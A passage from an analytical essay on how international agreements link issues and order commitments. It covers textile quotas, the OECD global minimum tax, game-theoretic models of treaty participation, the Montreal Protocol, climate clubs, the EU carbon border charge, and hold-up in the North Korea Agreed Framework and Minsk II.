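| 1998 | 17 | 33 | They again began with products that had no quotas |
| 2002 | 18 | 51 | They removed many quotas that exporters were barely using |
| 2005 | 49 | 100 | They had to end all remaining quotas |

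The importers could do this because the list of products in the agreement included many that had never been under quota. Freeing those products counted towards the targets without removing any quotas. Once those products ran out, governments chose quotas that exporters were not filling. The European Union chose 37 quotas for the 2002 step, and in 2000 exporters had used less than half of the amount allowed under 28 of them. After three of the four steps, the United States still had 701 of its original 758 quotas, the European Union 167 of 218 and Canada 239 of 295.

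Markets did open somewhat in the meantime, because the agreement also required the remaining quotas to grow faster. A quota that had been rising by 6 per cent a year rose by 6.96 per cent a year in the first stage. Over the decade, the faster growth made the quotas 17.8 per cent larger in the European Union, and 25 per cent larger in the United States, than they would have been under the old system. The importing countries argued that most quotas would therefore no longer restrict imports by 2005. Exporters replied that the faster growth had not significantly improved their access, and claimed that freeing products in the first two steps had really liberalised at most 3 per cent of imports, measured by 1990 value.

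The importing countries met every target, so this was a gradual rollout with full compliance. Exporters still had to wait until the last day for most of what they had bargained for, because the agreement counted products by volume and let the importers choose them. A target based on the number of binding quotas removed would have been much harder to meet by choosing products such as work gloves. The developing countries' own obligations were also delayed, but for less time. Most had until 2000 to apply the intellectual property rules, although the least developed had until 2006.

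### What developing countries gained and lost

The quotas did end on 1 January 2005. By then China had joined the WTO, which it had not done when governments struck the bargain. Bhattacharya and Elliott (2005) describe how excitement in developing countries turned to anxiety as the date approached, because of China's entry and changes in the industry and American trade policy. A simulation by Nordås predicted large gains in market share for China and India, and losses for countries that had faced no quotas or had not filled them. The quotas on Asian rivals had protected these smaller exporters. She thought that Mexico, eastern Europe and north Africa would lose less than the simulation implied, because shops increasingly wanted quick deliveries from nearby suppliers.

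The ten-year delay therefore postponed the benefit and also made it less certain. Some of the countries that had accepted patent rules for the sake of textile exports could expect to lose sales when the textile concessions took effect. Bangladesh had particular reason to worry because textiles and clothing provided about half of its industrial jobs in 2002.

Farm exporters gained less from the bargain. Industrial countries had agreed to negotiate on agriculture, but Nogués (2004), in *Unequal exchange*, reports that several years after the round, European tariffs on cereals averaged 47 per cent and reached as high as 180 per cent. Support for farmers in rich countries rose from $329 billion in 1997 to $362 billion in 1999, largely to compensate them for falling world prices. He also points out that developing countries had already carried out their market-access concessions, while those on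 textiles were unfinished and much of agriculture was still to be negotiated. He counts the loss of bargaining power as a separate cost of the round, because a country cannot offer the same concession twice.

Nogués concludes that developing countries gave more than they received. His evidence is strongest on the new rules, where he cites a preliminary estimate that some governments would have to spend more than their entire development budget to meet the standards on customs valuation, food safety and intellectual property. His evidence is weaker on tariffs, where he counts the developing countries' deeper cuts as part of the imbalance but accepts that opening their own markets often helped them grow. Nobody in this debate has compared the total effects on each country with what would have happened without the Uruguay Round, when the textile quotas might have continued. The record supports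 the claim that the exchange was unequal and late, but it does not establish that developing countries as a group would have done better without it.

### When one dispute blocks the rest

When two issues must be settled together, a dispute over one also blocks the other. Critics of linkage point to the Doha Round, which the WTO launched in 2001. Its opening declaration treated the conduct of the talks, their conclusion and the entry into force of the results as parts of a single undertaking. According to *Towards a More Balanced Approach to WTO Negotiations*, the single undertaking began as a way to stop talks from advancing only on the subjects some countries cared about, but became an almost untouchable principle. Wolfe reports that one side made progress on services depend on progress on agriculture, while the other made progress on agriculture depend on progress on services. Wilkinson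 (2017) recounts that in December 2015, after 14 years, members set the round aside and turned to single-issue talks among willing governments.

Linkage still had defenders when the Doha Round was in trouble. Separate negotiations on agriculture and services began in 2000, and Wolfe says they made no progress because countries that would lose on one subject had nothing to gain in the same negotiation. Governments reached separate agreements in the 1990s on telecommunications, financial services and information technology. Wolfe regards these as leftovers from the Uruguay Round, and suggests that they may have made Doha harder because their supporters already had what they wanted and stopped pressing for a wider deal. Those supporters were in the same position as A in the table once issue 1 is in force.

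Chatham House, a British research institute, also notes that the single undertaking makes agreement difficult but gives parties more scope to exchange one issue for another. Linkage is most useful for an element that some party would reject if it stood alone. An element that benefits everyone does not need linkage, which exposes it to unrelated disputes. WTO members eventually took that view of customs procedures and concluded a separate agreement on them. Doha's failure does not show how much harm the single undertaking did, because the round also had more participants than the Tokyo Round (151 by 2008, against 102) and a more complicated agenda.

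### The two-pillar tax agreement

In October 2021 more than 130 governments reached a political agreement on taxing multinational companies, through talks run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The agreement also joined issues with different winners, but no rule required all its parts to take effect together.

The talks began with a complaint about how online companies were taxed. Under existing rules, a country could tax a foreign company's profits mainly if the company had a physical presence there, so a search engine or online marketplace could earn a great deal from a country's residents and owe its government very little. France, the United Kingdom and others responded with digital services taxes, levies on the revenue of large online companies. Most of the companies that paid were American, and the United States threatened retaliatory tariffs.

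The proposed settlement, Pillar One, covered companies with worldwide revenue above €20 billion and profits above 10 per cent of revenue. Countries where a company's customers lived would gain the right to tax a quarter of its profit above the 10 per cent mark. A company with €100 billion in revenue and €30 billion in profit, for example, has €20 billion above the mark, so €5 billion would become taxable in those countries. In exchange, governments would repeal their digital services taxes and introduce no new ones until the end of 2023 or until the treaty took effect, whichever came first.

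Pillar Two set a minimum tax of 15 per cent on the profits of companies with revenue above €750 million. No government had to adopt it, but those that joined the agreement accepted that others could apply it. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea began applying it in 2024. The OECD estimated that year that the minimum tax would raise $155 billion to $192 billion a year worldwide. Its estimate for Pillar One was $17 billion to $32 billion a year. Both estimates predate the concessions made to the United States in 2026.

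Pillar One needed a treaty, and the OECD published a text in October 2023. The treaty could take effect only if ratified by at least 30 states holding at least 600 of 999 points, which the text distributed largely according to where the biggest companies have their headquarters. The United States held 486 points, leaving all the other states together with 513, too few for the treaty to take effect without it. Governments missed their target of signing by mid-2024. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the 2021 agreement had no force in the United States, and a year later the treaty was still not in effect.

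In the table's terms, the United States received some restraint on digital taxes but did not deliver the reallocation of profits. Governments that had held back a digital tax while they waited lost by this. The loss was limited because the promise to wait had an end date and countries that already had such taxes, including France and the United Kingdom, continued to collect them. Kenya, which also had a digital tax, had declined to join the 2021 agreement.

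Canada's case shows how hard the loss is to measure. Canada postponed its tax during the talks, refused to extend the pause, and passed the tax in 2024, retroactive to 2022, so the delay may not have cost it any revenue. Its Parliamentary Budget Officer had expected the tax to raise C$7.2 billion over five years. In June 2025 the government gave up the tax after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Tollison and Willett thought this kind of linkage, in which a state uses its strength on one issue to get its way on another, was the most common.

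### Top-up taxes and the American exemption

The minimum tax could start without every country because countries that adopt it can collect the tax that others leave uncollected. Suppose a German company earns €100 million in a country that taxes profits at 5 per cent. It pays €5 million there, which is €10 million less than the 15 per cent minimum requires (leaving aside an allowance for staff and equipment). The host country may collect the missing €10 million through a domestic top-up tax. If it does not, Germany may collect the money from the parent company. If Germany had not adopted the rules, other adopting countries where the group operates could divide the amount among themselves.

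The top-up tax removes much of the usual penalty for acting first. A country that raises its tax alone may see companies move their profits to a lower-tax country, which is a form of leakage. With the top-up, a company that moves its profits still owes 15 per cent, so partial adoption harms adopters less than it would if each country simply promised to charge 15 per cent. A host that keeps its 5 per cent rate gives revenue to other treasuries without lowering the company's bill, so it has a reason to adopt its own top-up tax.

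The protection depends on other countries' right to collect top-up tax, which the January 2026 arrangement restricted. American officials objected to foreign governments taxing American companies on profits earned elsewhere, and in 2025 Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that did so. Congress dropped the idea after the Group of Seven rich democracies agreed in principle to exempt American companies. Under the 2026 rules, companies headquartered in the United States no longer owe other countries top-up tax on profits earned in a low-tax host country or in the United States. They still owe any top-up tax that the host country itself charges.

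The United States has minimum taxes of its own, but it pools income from different countries when it taxes foreign profits. An American company that earns $100 million in a country with a 5 per cent tax and another $100 million in a country with a 25 per cent tax pays $30 million in total, an average of 15 per cent. That is generally enough for it to owe no further American tax on that income. A German company with the same profits would owe another $10 million, because the international minimum tax applies to profits in each country separately.

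If the low-tax host has its own top-up tax, the two companies pay the same. But the host now has less reason to keep or introduce one for American investors, since any top-up tax it doesn't collect may stay with the company instead of going to another government. How far this weakens the minimum tax depends on what those hosts decide. The participating governments have promised to review the arrangement by 2029.

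## Free riding and how many states must take part

Treaties that protect a shared resource usually have no equivalent of the top-up tax to protect the states that act first. Free riding therefore limits how many states will join, and it may leave members worse off than they would be with no agreement.

### A stable group of four

No court can force a state to keep a treaty, so a treaty lasts only if its members want to keep it. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) modelled how many states such an agreement can hold. A group is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Economists had used the same two conditions in 1983 to study price-fixing cartels, according to *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026).

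Suppose ten identical states can each limit a harmful activity. Each state that does so loses 3.5 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. If *k* states comply, each of them gets *k* − 3.5 and each outsider gets *k*.

| States that comply | Each complier | Each outsider | All ten together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 | 19.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 26 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 32.5 |
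| 10 | 6.5 | – | 65 |

Partial participation can hurt the states that comply and still help the world as a whole. When three of the ten states comply, each of the three is worse off than with no agreement, but the ten together gain 19.5 because the seven outsiders get 3 each.

A group of four is stable. If one member left, the other three would lose by complying, so they would stop too, and the leaver's payoff would fall from 0.5 to 0. An outsider that joined would get 1.5 instead of 4. Participation by all ten states would give each of them 6.5, but it is not stable, because a state that left would get 9. The other nine would keep complying, since each would still gain 5.5.

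Each member of the group of four stays only because the other three would stop complying if it left. If they kept complying out of loyalty to the treaty, a member would do better by leaving, because it would get 3 instead of 0.5.

The size of the stable group depends on the problem. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, finds that on some problems even three countries cannot sustain full cooperation, while on others 200 can. In the example, raising the cost of restraint from 3.5 to 8.5 would increase the stable group from four states to nine. But full participation would then be worth only 15 to the ten states together, instead of 65, so high participation can be a sign that there was little to gain from cooperating.

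The FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, reproduces a version of the model from a 1992 draft by Barrett, in which states also choose how much to cut. Without an agreement, ten states get 3,800 each. If three sign, they get 4,600 each and the outsiders get 6,200. A fourth state would get only 5,600 by signing, so it stays out. The treaty raises the combined payoff from 38,000 to 57,200, about 12 per cent of the possible gain, since full cooperation would bring 200,000. The signatories gain a little because they choose their cuts to suit the size of their group. Under a treaty that fixes the cuts in advance, a small group can end up worse off than with no agreement.

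### When leakage turns the total negative

Suppose four of ten states comply, and part of the activity they give up moves to the other six. This leakage reduces the benefit of the four states' restraint, but they still give up just as much.

| Share that leaks | Each complier | Each outsider | All ten together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5 | 4 | 26 |
| 12.5 per cent | 0 | 3.5 | 21 |
| 30 per cent | −0.7 | 2.8 | 14 |
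| 65 per cent | −2.1 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 80 per cent | −2.7 | 0.8 | −6 |

The total turns negative once more than 65 per cent of the reduction leaks, however many states comply. The threshold was 25 per cent in the earlier example of two countries, and it is higher here because ten states share the benefit of whatever reduction remains. The share that leaks can exceed the share of output that moves. If 40 per cent of output moves to factories that pollute twice as much per unit, 80 per cent of the reduction is lost.

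The complying states start to lose at 12.5 per cent, long before the world as a whole does. A group that considered only its own interests would stop complying at that point. Partial participation can therefore harm the world only if some states keep complying after they have started to lose, perhaps because they have misjudged the leakage or feel bound by their promise.

### Minimum participation clauses

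Under a minimum participation clause, an agreement binds no state until a stated number or share of states has joined, which protects early joiners. With a threshold of four, the first three states in the example can ratify without risking the loss of 0.5. Almost all international environmental treaties have such a clause, according to *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), although little is known about how well it promotes cooperation.

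A higher threshold can also discourage free riding. If the treaty takes effect only if all ten states ratify, a state that refuses gets 0 instead of 6.5. But once the other nine have ratified, they may abandon that rule, since they could gain 5.5 each by going ahead without the tenth. The tenth state may count on their doing so.

A high threshold delays the treaty. Suppose one state ratifies each year. With a threshold of four, the treaty starts in year four, attracts no further members and produces 26 a year. With a threshold of ten that everyone believes, it starts in year ten and produces 65 a year. The ten states forgo 156 while they wait for the higher threshold to be met, and they need four years of full participation to make that up. If the tenth state never ratifies, the treaty never starts and they get nothing.

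Measures under the Antarctic Treaty need the approval of every state with a vote before they take effect, which can take many years. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) reports that measures on tourism insurance (adopted in 2004), environmental liability (2005) and passenger landings (2009) are still not in force.

States that plan to stay out of a treaty may still support a threshold. In *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice model countries that choose the threshold before deciding whether to sign. They find that only some of the countries form a group, and that the threshold clause keeps it stable. In an earlier version (2003), they write that this explains why all countries often agree on a minimum even when some do not intend to sign. In the ten-state example, each of the six states that stay out gets 4 from the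 treaty.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol combined a participation threshold with penalties for staying out and help for poorer members. The original text, published in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), required members to freeze their consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, at the 1986 level. They then had to cut it by 20 per cent from mid-1993 and by 50 per cent from mid-1998.

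The Montreal Protocol could take effect on 1 January 1989 at the earliest, and only if at least eleven states or regional organisations had ratified it and together accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the controlled substances in 1986. The consumption test mattered more than the number of ratifications, because eleven small states could have done little for the ozone layer. Mexico ratified first, in March 1988, but had no obligations while larger consumers decided whether to ratify. By the end of 1988, 29 states and the European Economic Community had ratified, so the treaty took effect on the earliest possible date.

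Members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year. They also agreed to list products containing the chemicals and later ban imports of those products from non-members. From 1993, an industrial country's exports of the chemicals to non-members counted toward its own consumption limit. These rules made it hard for producers to move to non-member countries and sell back to members. Non-members that could show full compliance could be exempted, so the penalty depended more on conduct than on membership. Late joiners gained no advantage either, because they immediately had to meet all the obligations then in force.

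The ten-state example shows why such penalties work better once many states have joined. A state that complies loses 3.5 and gains 1 from its own compliance, so staying out leaves it 2.5 better off. Suppose each member can impose a trade loss of 0.5 on each outsider without losing anything itself. Four members impose a total penalty of 2 on each outsider, which is too small to make any of them join. Six members impose 3, which is more than 2.5, so a seventh state joins. Each new member raises the penalty on the remaining outsiders, until all ten states are in. If the agreement took effect only once six states had joined, this process could start without early joiners having to comply before then. Proposals for AI agreements would use controls on chip exports as a similar penalty.

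Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year could delay each control by ten years, as long as they stayed below that level. This phase-in was generous enough that a country of a billion people could lawfully have consumed 300,000 tonnes a year. The treaty also committed its parties to "facilitate" aid for switching to substitutes, without stating an amount. Neither China nor India had joined by the end of 1989.

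In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which industrial countries pay developing members' agreed extra costs of complying. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. A change to the ten-state example shows why rich countries might pay. If one state valued each state's restraint at 4 instead of 1, it would comply even if no other state did, and it would gain by paying any other state between 2.5 and 4 to comply.

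Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, and the parties have cut their use of ozone-depleting substances by about 98 per cent since 1990. Finus (2004), in *Modesty pays*, acknowledges that the standard model cannot explain participation on this scale. He lists changes to the model that might, including payments between members and minimum participation clauses, both of which the Montreal Protocol had.

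A common objection is that the treaty succeeded because substitutes were cheap. If restraint had cost a state less than the 1 it brought each state in the example, every state would have held back without a treaty. Industrial countries cut their use of CFCs faster than the 1987 text required, which supports this view. But governments did not treat the problem as solved in 1987, when they agreed only to cut CFCs by 50 per cent over a decade and to freeze halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, with a review every four years. They moved to a complete phase-out in the 1990s, when substitutes had become available. The prospect of controls had also given chemical companies a reason to develop substitutes.

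Cheap substitutes explain less about developing countries, where consumption was still growing and factories would have had to pay for new equipment. The timing of China's and India's accession suggests that money mattered, although both also faced trade restrictions and a world market moving away from CFCs. The treaty probably needed both the substitutes and the incentives. Without affordable substitutes, the penalty and the payments would have had to be much larger, and there is no good evidence that governments would have accepted that.

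### Nordhaus's climate club

Climate change is a harder case because cutting emissions affects almost the whole economy. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) estimates that countries acting separately would set a carbon price (a charge for each ton of carbon dioxide emitted) at only about 12 per cent of the efficient level, because most of the damage from a country's emissions falls on other countries. He proposes a club whose members charge at least an agreed carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members.

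His simulation divides the world into 15 regions and tests 44 versions of the club, combining carbon prices of $12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a ton with tariffs from 0 to 10 per cent. He uses a stricter test of stability than Barrett's, under which no group of regions can gain by joining or leaving together. He illustrates the choice for the United States at a carbon price of $25, assuming the other high-income countries have joined. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

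| Tariff on non-members | United States joins | United States stays out | Gain from joining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4 per cent | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Without a tariff on non-members, joining a climate agreement adds $11.6 billion to the United States' cost of cutting emissions and saves it only $3.4 billion in climate damage. With the tariff, staying out costs it $15.6 billion in trade, while joining brings a trade gain of $36.7 billion from taxing other countries' goods. That gain disappears once every country has joined, and members then stay only to avoid the penalty. At a 2 per cent tariff, the penalty would cost the United States $10 billion a year, not much more than the $8.2 billion it would save on climate policy by leaving.

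No region joins at any carbon price without a tariff on non-members. At $25, a 3 per cent tariff achieves all the potential gains from cooperation, and at $50 a 5 per cent tariff achieves nearly all of them. The best $50 clubs raise world income by $312 billion a year, compared with $63 billion when countries act separately. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff does not bring every region in. A more demanding package can therefore achieve less. With medium tariffs, the world average carbon price is lower under the $100 target than under the $50 target, because most regions prefer the penalty to the cost of cutting emissions.

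The penalty can also leave outsiders worse off than if there were no club, whereas without it the members bear the loss from partial participation. In 12 per cent of the cases with a tariff, regions do worse than they would without cooperation. South Africa and the Eurasian region lose most often because their production is carbon-intensive, which makes both joining and staying out expensive.

Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. If they did, the members' trade gains would shrink or become losses. He proposes amending trade law to permit the tariffs and forbid retaliation, but this would require an agreement among many of the same states. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. The simulation also excludes payments between regions, because Nordhaus thinks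 endless bargaining over shares would destabilise the club. The Montreal Protocol's fund suggests that payments can work when they are tied to the costs of complying.

### Leakage and the European Union's carbon charge

Economic models of climate policy commonly predict that between about 5 and 30 per cent of a region's emissions cut will leak, meaning that higher emissions elsewhere will offset it. Studies of the European Union's carbon market have mostly found little leakage so far, but they don't show that the models are wrong, because the EU gave industries exposed to foreign competition many of their allowances free and carbon prices were low for much of the period.

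Even the upper end of that range would be well below the 65 per cent threshold in the ten-state example, though the real threshold depends on what the cuts cost. If a region raised its carbon price to match the worldwide damage from a ton of emissions, its last ton of cuts would cost as much as it was worth to the world. Any leakage would make that last ton a net loss, but the cheaper cuts would still be worthwhile.

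The EU has begun to replace free allowances with a charge on imports, the carbon border adjustment mechanism, which has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. Importers must buy certificates for the carbon dioxide emitted in making these goods, at a price that follows that of EU allowances. The number of certificates is adjusted for the free allowances that EU producers still receive, according to the National Law Review's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026). The exemption for importers below 50 tonnes a year is meant to excuse about 90 per cent of importers while keeping at least 99 per cent of the emissions covered, according to Mondaq's *Operationalisation And Simplification Of The EU CBAM* (2026).

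A company can reduce what it owes under the EU's carbon border charge without reducing its emissions. Suppose a foreign steelmaker has two mills of equal size, one emitting 1 ton of carbon dioxide per ton of steel and the other 2, and sells half its output in Europe. If it sends Europe only the cleaner steel and sells the rest elsewhere, it owes less but its total emissions stay the same. Mondaq's *EU’s CBAM Downstream Extension And Anti-Circumvention Amendments* (2026) describes this practice, known as resource shuffling, and another in which producers turn steel into goods that the charge does not cover, such as screws or metal furniture.

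On 1 December 2026 EU governments and the European Parliament reached a provisional deal to limit both practices. It would cover 417 more kinds of processed goods from 2028. According to SteelOrbis' *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on CBAM extension*, this would raise the annual value of covered imports from €111 billion to €265 billion. EU governments had also wanted importers to prove, for some goods and places of origin, that no harmful shuffling had taken place.

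The charge targets leakage, and Nordhaus found that such charges do little to make other countries join. This is because a country pays only on what it exports, and much of its pollution may come from goods it doesn't export. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity.

The European scheme could encourage other countries to price carbon, because importers may deduct carbon prices that producers have already paid abroad, after subtracting refunds and free allowances. A foreign government that prices carbon can keep money that would otherwise go to the EU, much as a host country keeps revenue by adopting its own top-up tax. SteelOrbis' *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* lists systems in Turkey, China, India, South Korea and the United Kingdom among those that qualify. Their inclusion does not show that the charge caused those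 governments to act. Importers will buy their first certificates only in 2027, so it is too early to measure the charge's effect on emissions or on other countries' policies.

### Unequal states, repeated dealings and domestic politics

Assuming that states are identical makes the stable-coalition model easy to solve but leaves out much of what happens in negotiations. Research on unequal states has produced differing results. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010), which applies the theory to space debris, cites work by Barrett and McGinty in which differences in costs and benefits allow larger groups and larger gains. The 2026 review of environmental agreements reports a less encouraging result by Pavlova and de Zeeuw. In their model, large groups form only if they include countries that contribute little to the common good. Judging the agreement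 by its number of members would then exaggerate what it achieves.

States also deal with one another repeatedly, so they can punish a defector later. If one of ten complying states defects for a year, it gains 2.5. The others could deter this by threatening to suspend their own restraint the following year, which would leave the defector 6.5 worse off. But carrying out the threat would also leave each of them 6.5 worse off than if they forgave the defector and resumed full cooperation. They would be tempted to renegotiate, and a state that expects this has little to fear from defecting. Barrett's 1994 paper also models repeated dealings in which the parties can renegotiate, and again finds that treaties can do little when they rely on self-enforcement. Trade penalties are more credible if they benefit the states that impose them, as Nordhaus assumes small tariffs do.

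Governments also answer to groups at home. Nordhaus assumes that each country maximises its economic welfare and explicitly leaves out partisan and short-sighted behaviour. A government may reject a treaty that would benefit the country because a few industries would bear the cost, or join a costly one because voters want it to. Domestic pressure can also weaken a penalty after states have agreed to it. The EU's December 2026 deal would allow temporary exemptions from the carbon charge if prices in the EU rose for a sustained period, as The Brussels Times' *EU agrees to tighten carbon rules with new taxes on imports* reports. Foreign producers could then face a lower charge when European buyers were under the most pressure.

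## Which commitment comes first

A government can also go back on a package because it already has what it wanted. The parts of a package rarely all take effect on the same day, so one party usually delivers before another. That party loses leverage, because the others then have its contribution whether or not they make their own. Economists call it hold-up when a party that has already received what it wanted refuses to deliver its own part or demands more for it.

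Suppose A and B each promise to take one step. Each step lowers the payoff of the party that takes it by 3 and raises the other's by 5.

| What happens | A | B | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both deliver | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A delivers and B refuses | −3 | 5 | 2 |
| A delivers, then pays B an extra 4 to deliver | −2 | 6 | 4 |

In the last row, B already has its 5 and would lose 3 by delivering, so it asks for at least 3 more. A would give up to 5 to get B's step. If they settle on 4, both elements are in force and the compliance rate is 100 per cent, but A is worse off than with no agreement. If A expects this, it will not go first, and B has the same reason to wait.

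A's risk depends heavily on whether it can reverse its step. Suppose A can recover 2 of the 3 it spent and take away B's gain of 5. If B refuses to deliver, A ends up at −1 and B at 0, so B does better to deliver and get 2. The worst position is to owe a permanent step in exchange for one that the other side can undo. Even going second does not protect a party in that position. If A has to destroy its uranium stock and B has to lift sanctions, B can lift them first, wait until the uranium is gone, and then reimpose them.

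### Ways to protect whoever goes first

The simplest remedy is for both parties to act at the same time, but this is impossible when one side has to build a power station. The parties can instead begin with steps that are easy to reverse, or divide the exchange into many small steps, and leave the permanent ones until each has seen how the other behaves.

A third party can also hold a payment until inspectors confirm that the other side has carried out its commitment. Talks between the United States and Iran in June 2026 produced a similar arrangement. According to *Vance* (2026), a report in the Hungarian newspaper Magyar Hírlap, the American vice president said that Qatar and the United States would oversee the amount and timing of payments from Iran's frozen assets. But the United States was a party to the bargain, so this arrangement protected Iran less than a neutral holder would have.

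Snapback is a rule that quickly restores suspended penalties when a party breaks its commitments. It makes lifting a penalty early less risky for states, but gives no similar protection to the party under the penalty.

These remedies help only parties that would deliver if they felt safe. When an exchange breaks down, the order of steps may be at fault, or one party may have been unwilling to deliver in any order. Unwillingness is more likely if a party refuses an order that would have protected it, or prepares to break its promise before the other side has failed to deliver. Neither sign is conclusive, because a party that fears hold-up may also make such preparations.

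### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

In the early 1990s North Korea had a small working reactor that could produce plutonium for weapons and was building two larger ones. An October 1994 agreement with the United States ended an 18-month crisis over its nuclear programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. North Korea would freeze its reactors and later dismantle them. In return, an American-led consortium would supply two light-water reactors, which are less suited to making weapons material, and fuel oil until the first was ready.

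The table compares the order of steps in the *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994) with what happened. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, circulated the framework as an official document.

| Step | When it was due | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| North Korea freezes its reactors | Within one month | It did so, and the IAEA monitored the freeze |
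| The United States and its partners deliver fuel oil | Within three months, reaching 500,000 tons a year | They delivered oil until late 2002, often behind schedule |
| The parties conclude a contract for the new reactors | Within six months | They concluded it in December 1995, almost eight months late |
| The consortium finishes the new reactors | By 2003 | It poured the first concrete in August 2002 and never finished |
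| North Korea accepts full inspections | Before key nuclear parts arrived | The reactor project never got that far |
| North Korea finishes dismantling its reactors | When the new reactors were complete | It never dismantled them |

The consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), did not begin contract talks with North Korea until September 1995, according to the United States Information Agency (USIA 1995). The oil was a smaller commitment, with a first target of 150,000 tons by October 1995, according to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear threats. But the American Congress was reluctant to pay for the oil.

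Each side kept its most valuable concession until late in the exchange. North Korea moved first by freezing its nuclear facilities, but it could restart them. According to KEDO, the freeze covered the working reactor, the two unfinished ones and a partly built plant for extracting plutonium from spent fuel. North Korea kept all of these, the spent fuel stayed in the country, and dismantling, the permanent step, came last. The United States could also hold back the key nuclear parts until inspectors had checked how much plutonium North Korea had already made.

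The weakness was the nine years between the freeze and the target date for the promised reactors. Over that long, even a reversible step causes permanent losses. North Korea lost years of plutonium production while its own unfinished reactors deteriorated, and the United States could not recover the oil that North Korea had burned.

In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb. They said North Korean officials had admitted it, which North Korea later denied. KEDO stopped the oil shipments in December. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, restarted its reactor and, in January 2003, announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, the year KEDO ended the reactor project.

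In the 1994 agreement, North Korea promised to carry out a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment plants, although the agreement did not list enrichment among the activities to freeze. North Korea appears to have begun acquiring enrichment equipment in the late 1990s, when the new reactors were behind schedule but not yet overdue. A government that never meant to give up nuclear weapons would have done this, and so might one that wanted insurance against American hold-up. Full inspections could have helped to distinguish these motives. Whatever North Korea intended, the agreed order was flawed because it put off those inspections until much of the reactor project was complete.

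Partial compliance probably left the United States and its allies better off than no agreement would have. The plutonium programme stopped for eight years, and neither of the larger reactors ever operated. North Korea received oil but neither of the new reactors.

### Elections or the border in Minsk II

The Agreed Framework at least had a clear order, whereas the parties to Minsk II never agreed on what order they had accepted. Minsk II was a thirteen-point package from February 2015, meant to end the war that had begun in eastern Ukraine the year before. Armed groups backed by Russia held parts of Donetsk and Luhansk provinces and a stretch of the border with Russia. Russia's ambassador sent the text to the United Nations, and the quotations here come from the English version in Churkin's *Letter dated 12 February 2015 from the Permanent Representative* (2015).

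Under point 9, Ukraine would regain control of its border "starting on the first day after the local elections". The handover would end only after a full political settlement, including a new constitution that gave more power to the regions. Ukraine had to agree on parts of that reform with representatives of the areas the armed groups held. Point 10 required the "withdrawal of all foreign armed formations" but gave no date.

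Russia read the points as a timetable in which Ukraine would first settle the areas' legal status and hold elections, and then regain control of the border. TASS, the Russian state news agency, described the order this way, and even Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian outlet, wrote in its summary of the text that Ukraine would regain control only after elections.

Ukraine's government argued that security had to come first. Point 12 required the elections to meet the standards of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), and other points required them to follow Ukrainian law. Ukraine maintained that such a vote was impossible while armed groups ran the area and Russia could send in troops and weapons, so foreign forces had to leave and Ukraine had to secure the border beforehand. An earlier protocol, which appears in the Kyiv Post's *OSCE releases the 12-point protocol agreements*,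 had provided for permanent OSCE border monitoring without tying it to elections.

On the border alone, the Russian reading is closer to the words of point 9. Ukraine had the better argument about the conditions for a free election, and nothing in point 10 allowed foreign forces to stay until after the vote.

Each side also had reason to fear going first, because its step would have been hard to reverse and the other side could then have refused to do its part. If Ukraine went first, it would give legal standing to local authorities it did not control, and the package barred it from removing the newly elected officials before their terms ended. Russia could then keep the border open. If Russia and the armed groups went first, Ukraine could retake the territory and abandon the political reforms.

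Frank-Walter Steinmeier, Germany's foreign minister, proposed making part of the exchange simultaneous. The areas' special status would take effect provisionally on election day and become permanent if the OSCE judged the vote free and fair. Ukraine accepted the formula in 2019, but the formula did not specify who would control the territory and the border on the day of the vote, and the elections never took place.

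A better order would probably not have saved Minsk II. Russian-backed forces captured the town of Debaltseve days after the ceasefire began. Russia denied having troops in the area, so it could hardly accept a date for withdrawing them. Ukraine's parliament gave the constitutional changes preliminary approval in August 2015 but never held the final vote, partly because many Ukrainians opposed concessions made under military pressure. In February 2022 Russia recognised the two regions as independent states and invaded Ukraine three days later. The dispute over the order gave both governments a reason to wait, but the invasion is strong evidence that Russia had other reasons for not carrying out its commitments.

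### The order of steps after civil wars

Researchers can rarely separate the effect of order from the effect of intent in a single case, so evidence from many agreements is useful. *Sequencing the Peace* (Joshi, Melander and Quinn, 2017) studies the first election after a civil-war settlement, using data on how parties carried out comprehensive peace agreements between 1989 and 2012. It uses survival analysis to estimate how the risk that peace will break down changes over time and with the conditions in a country.

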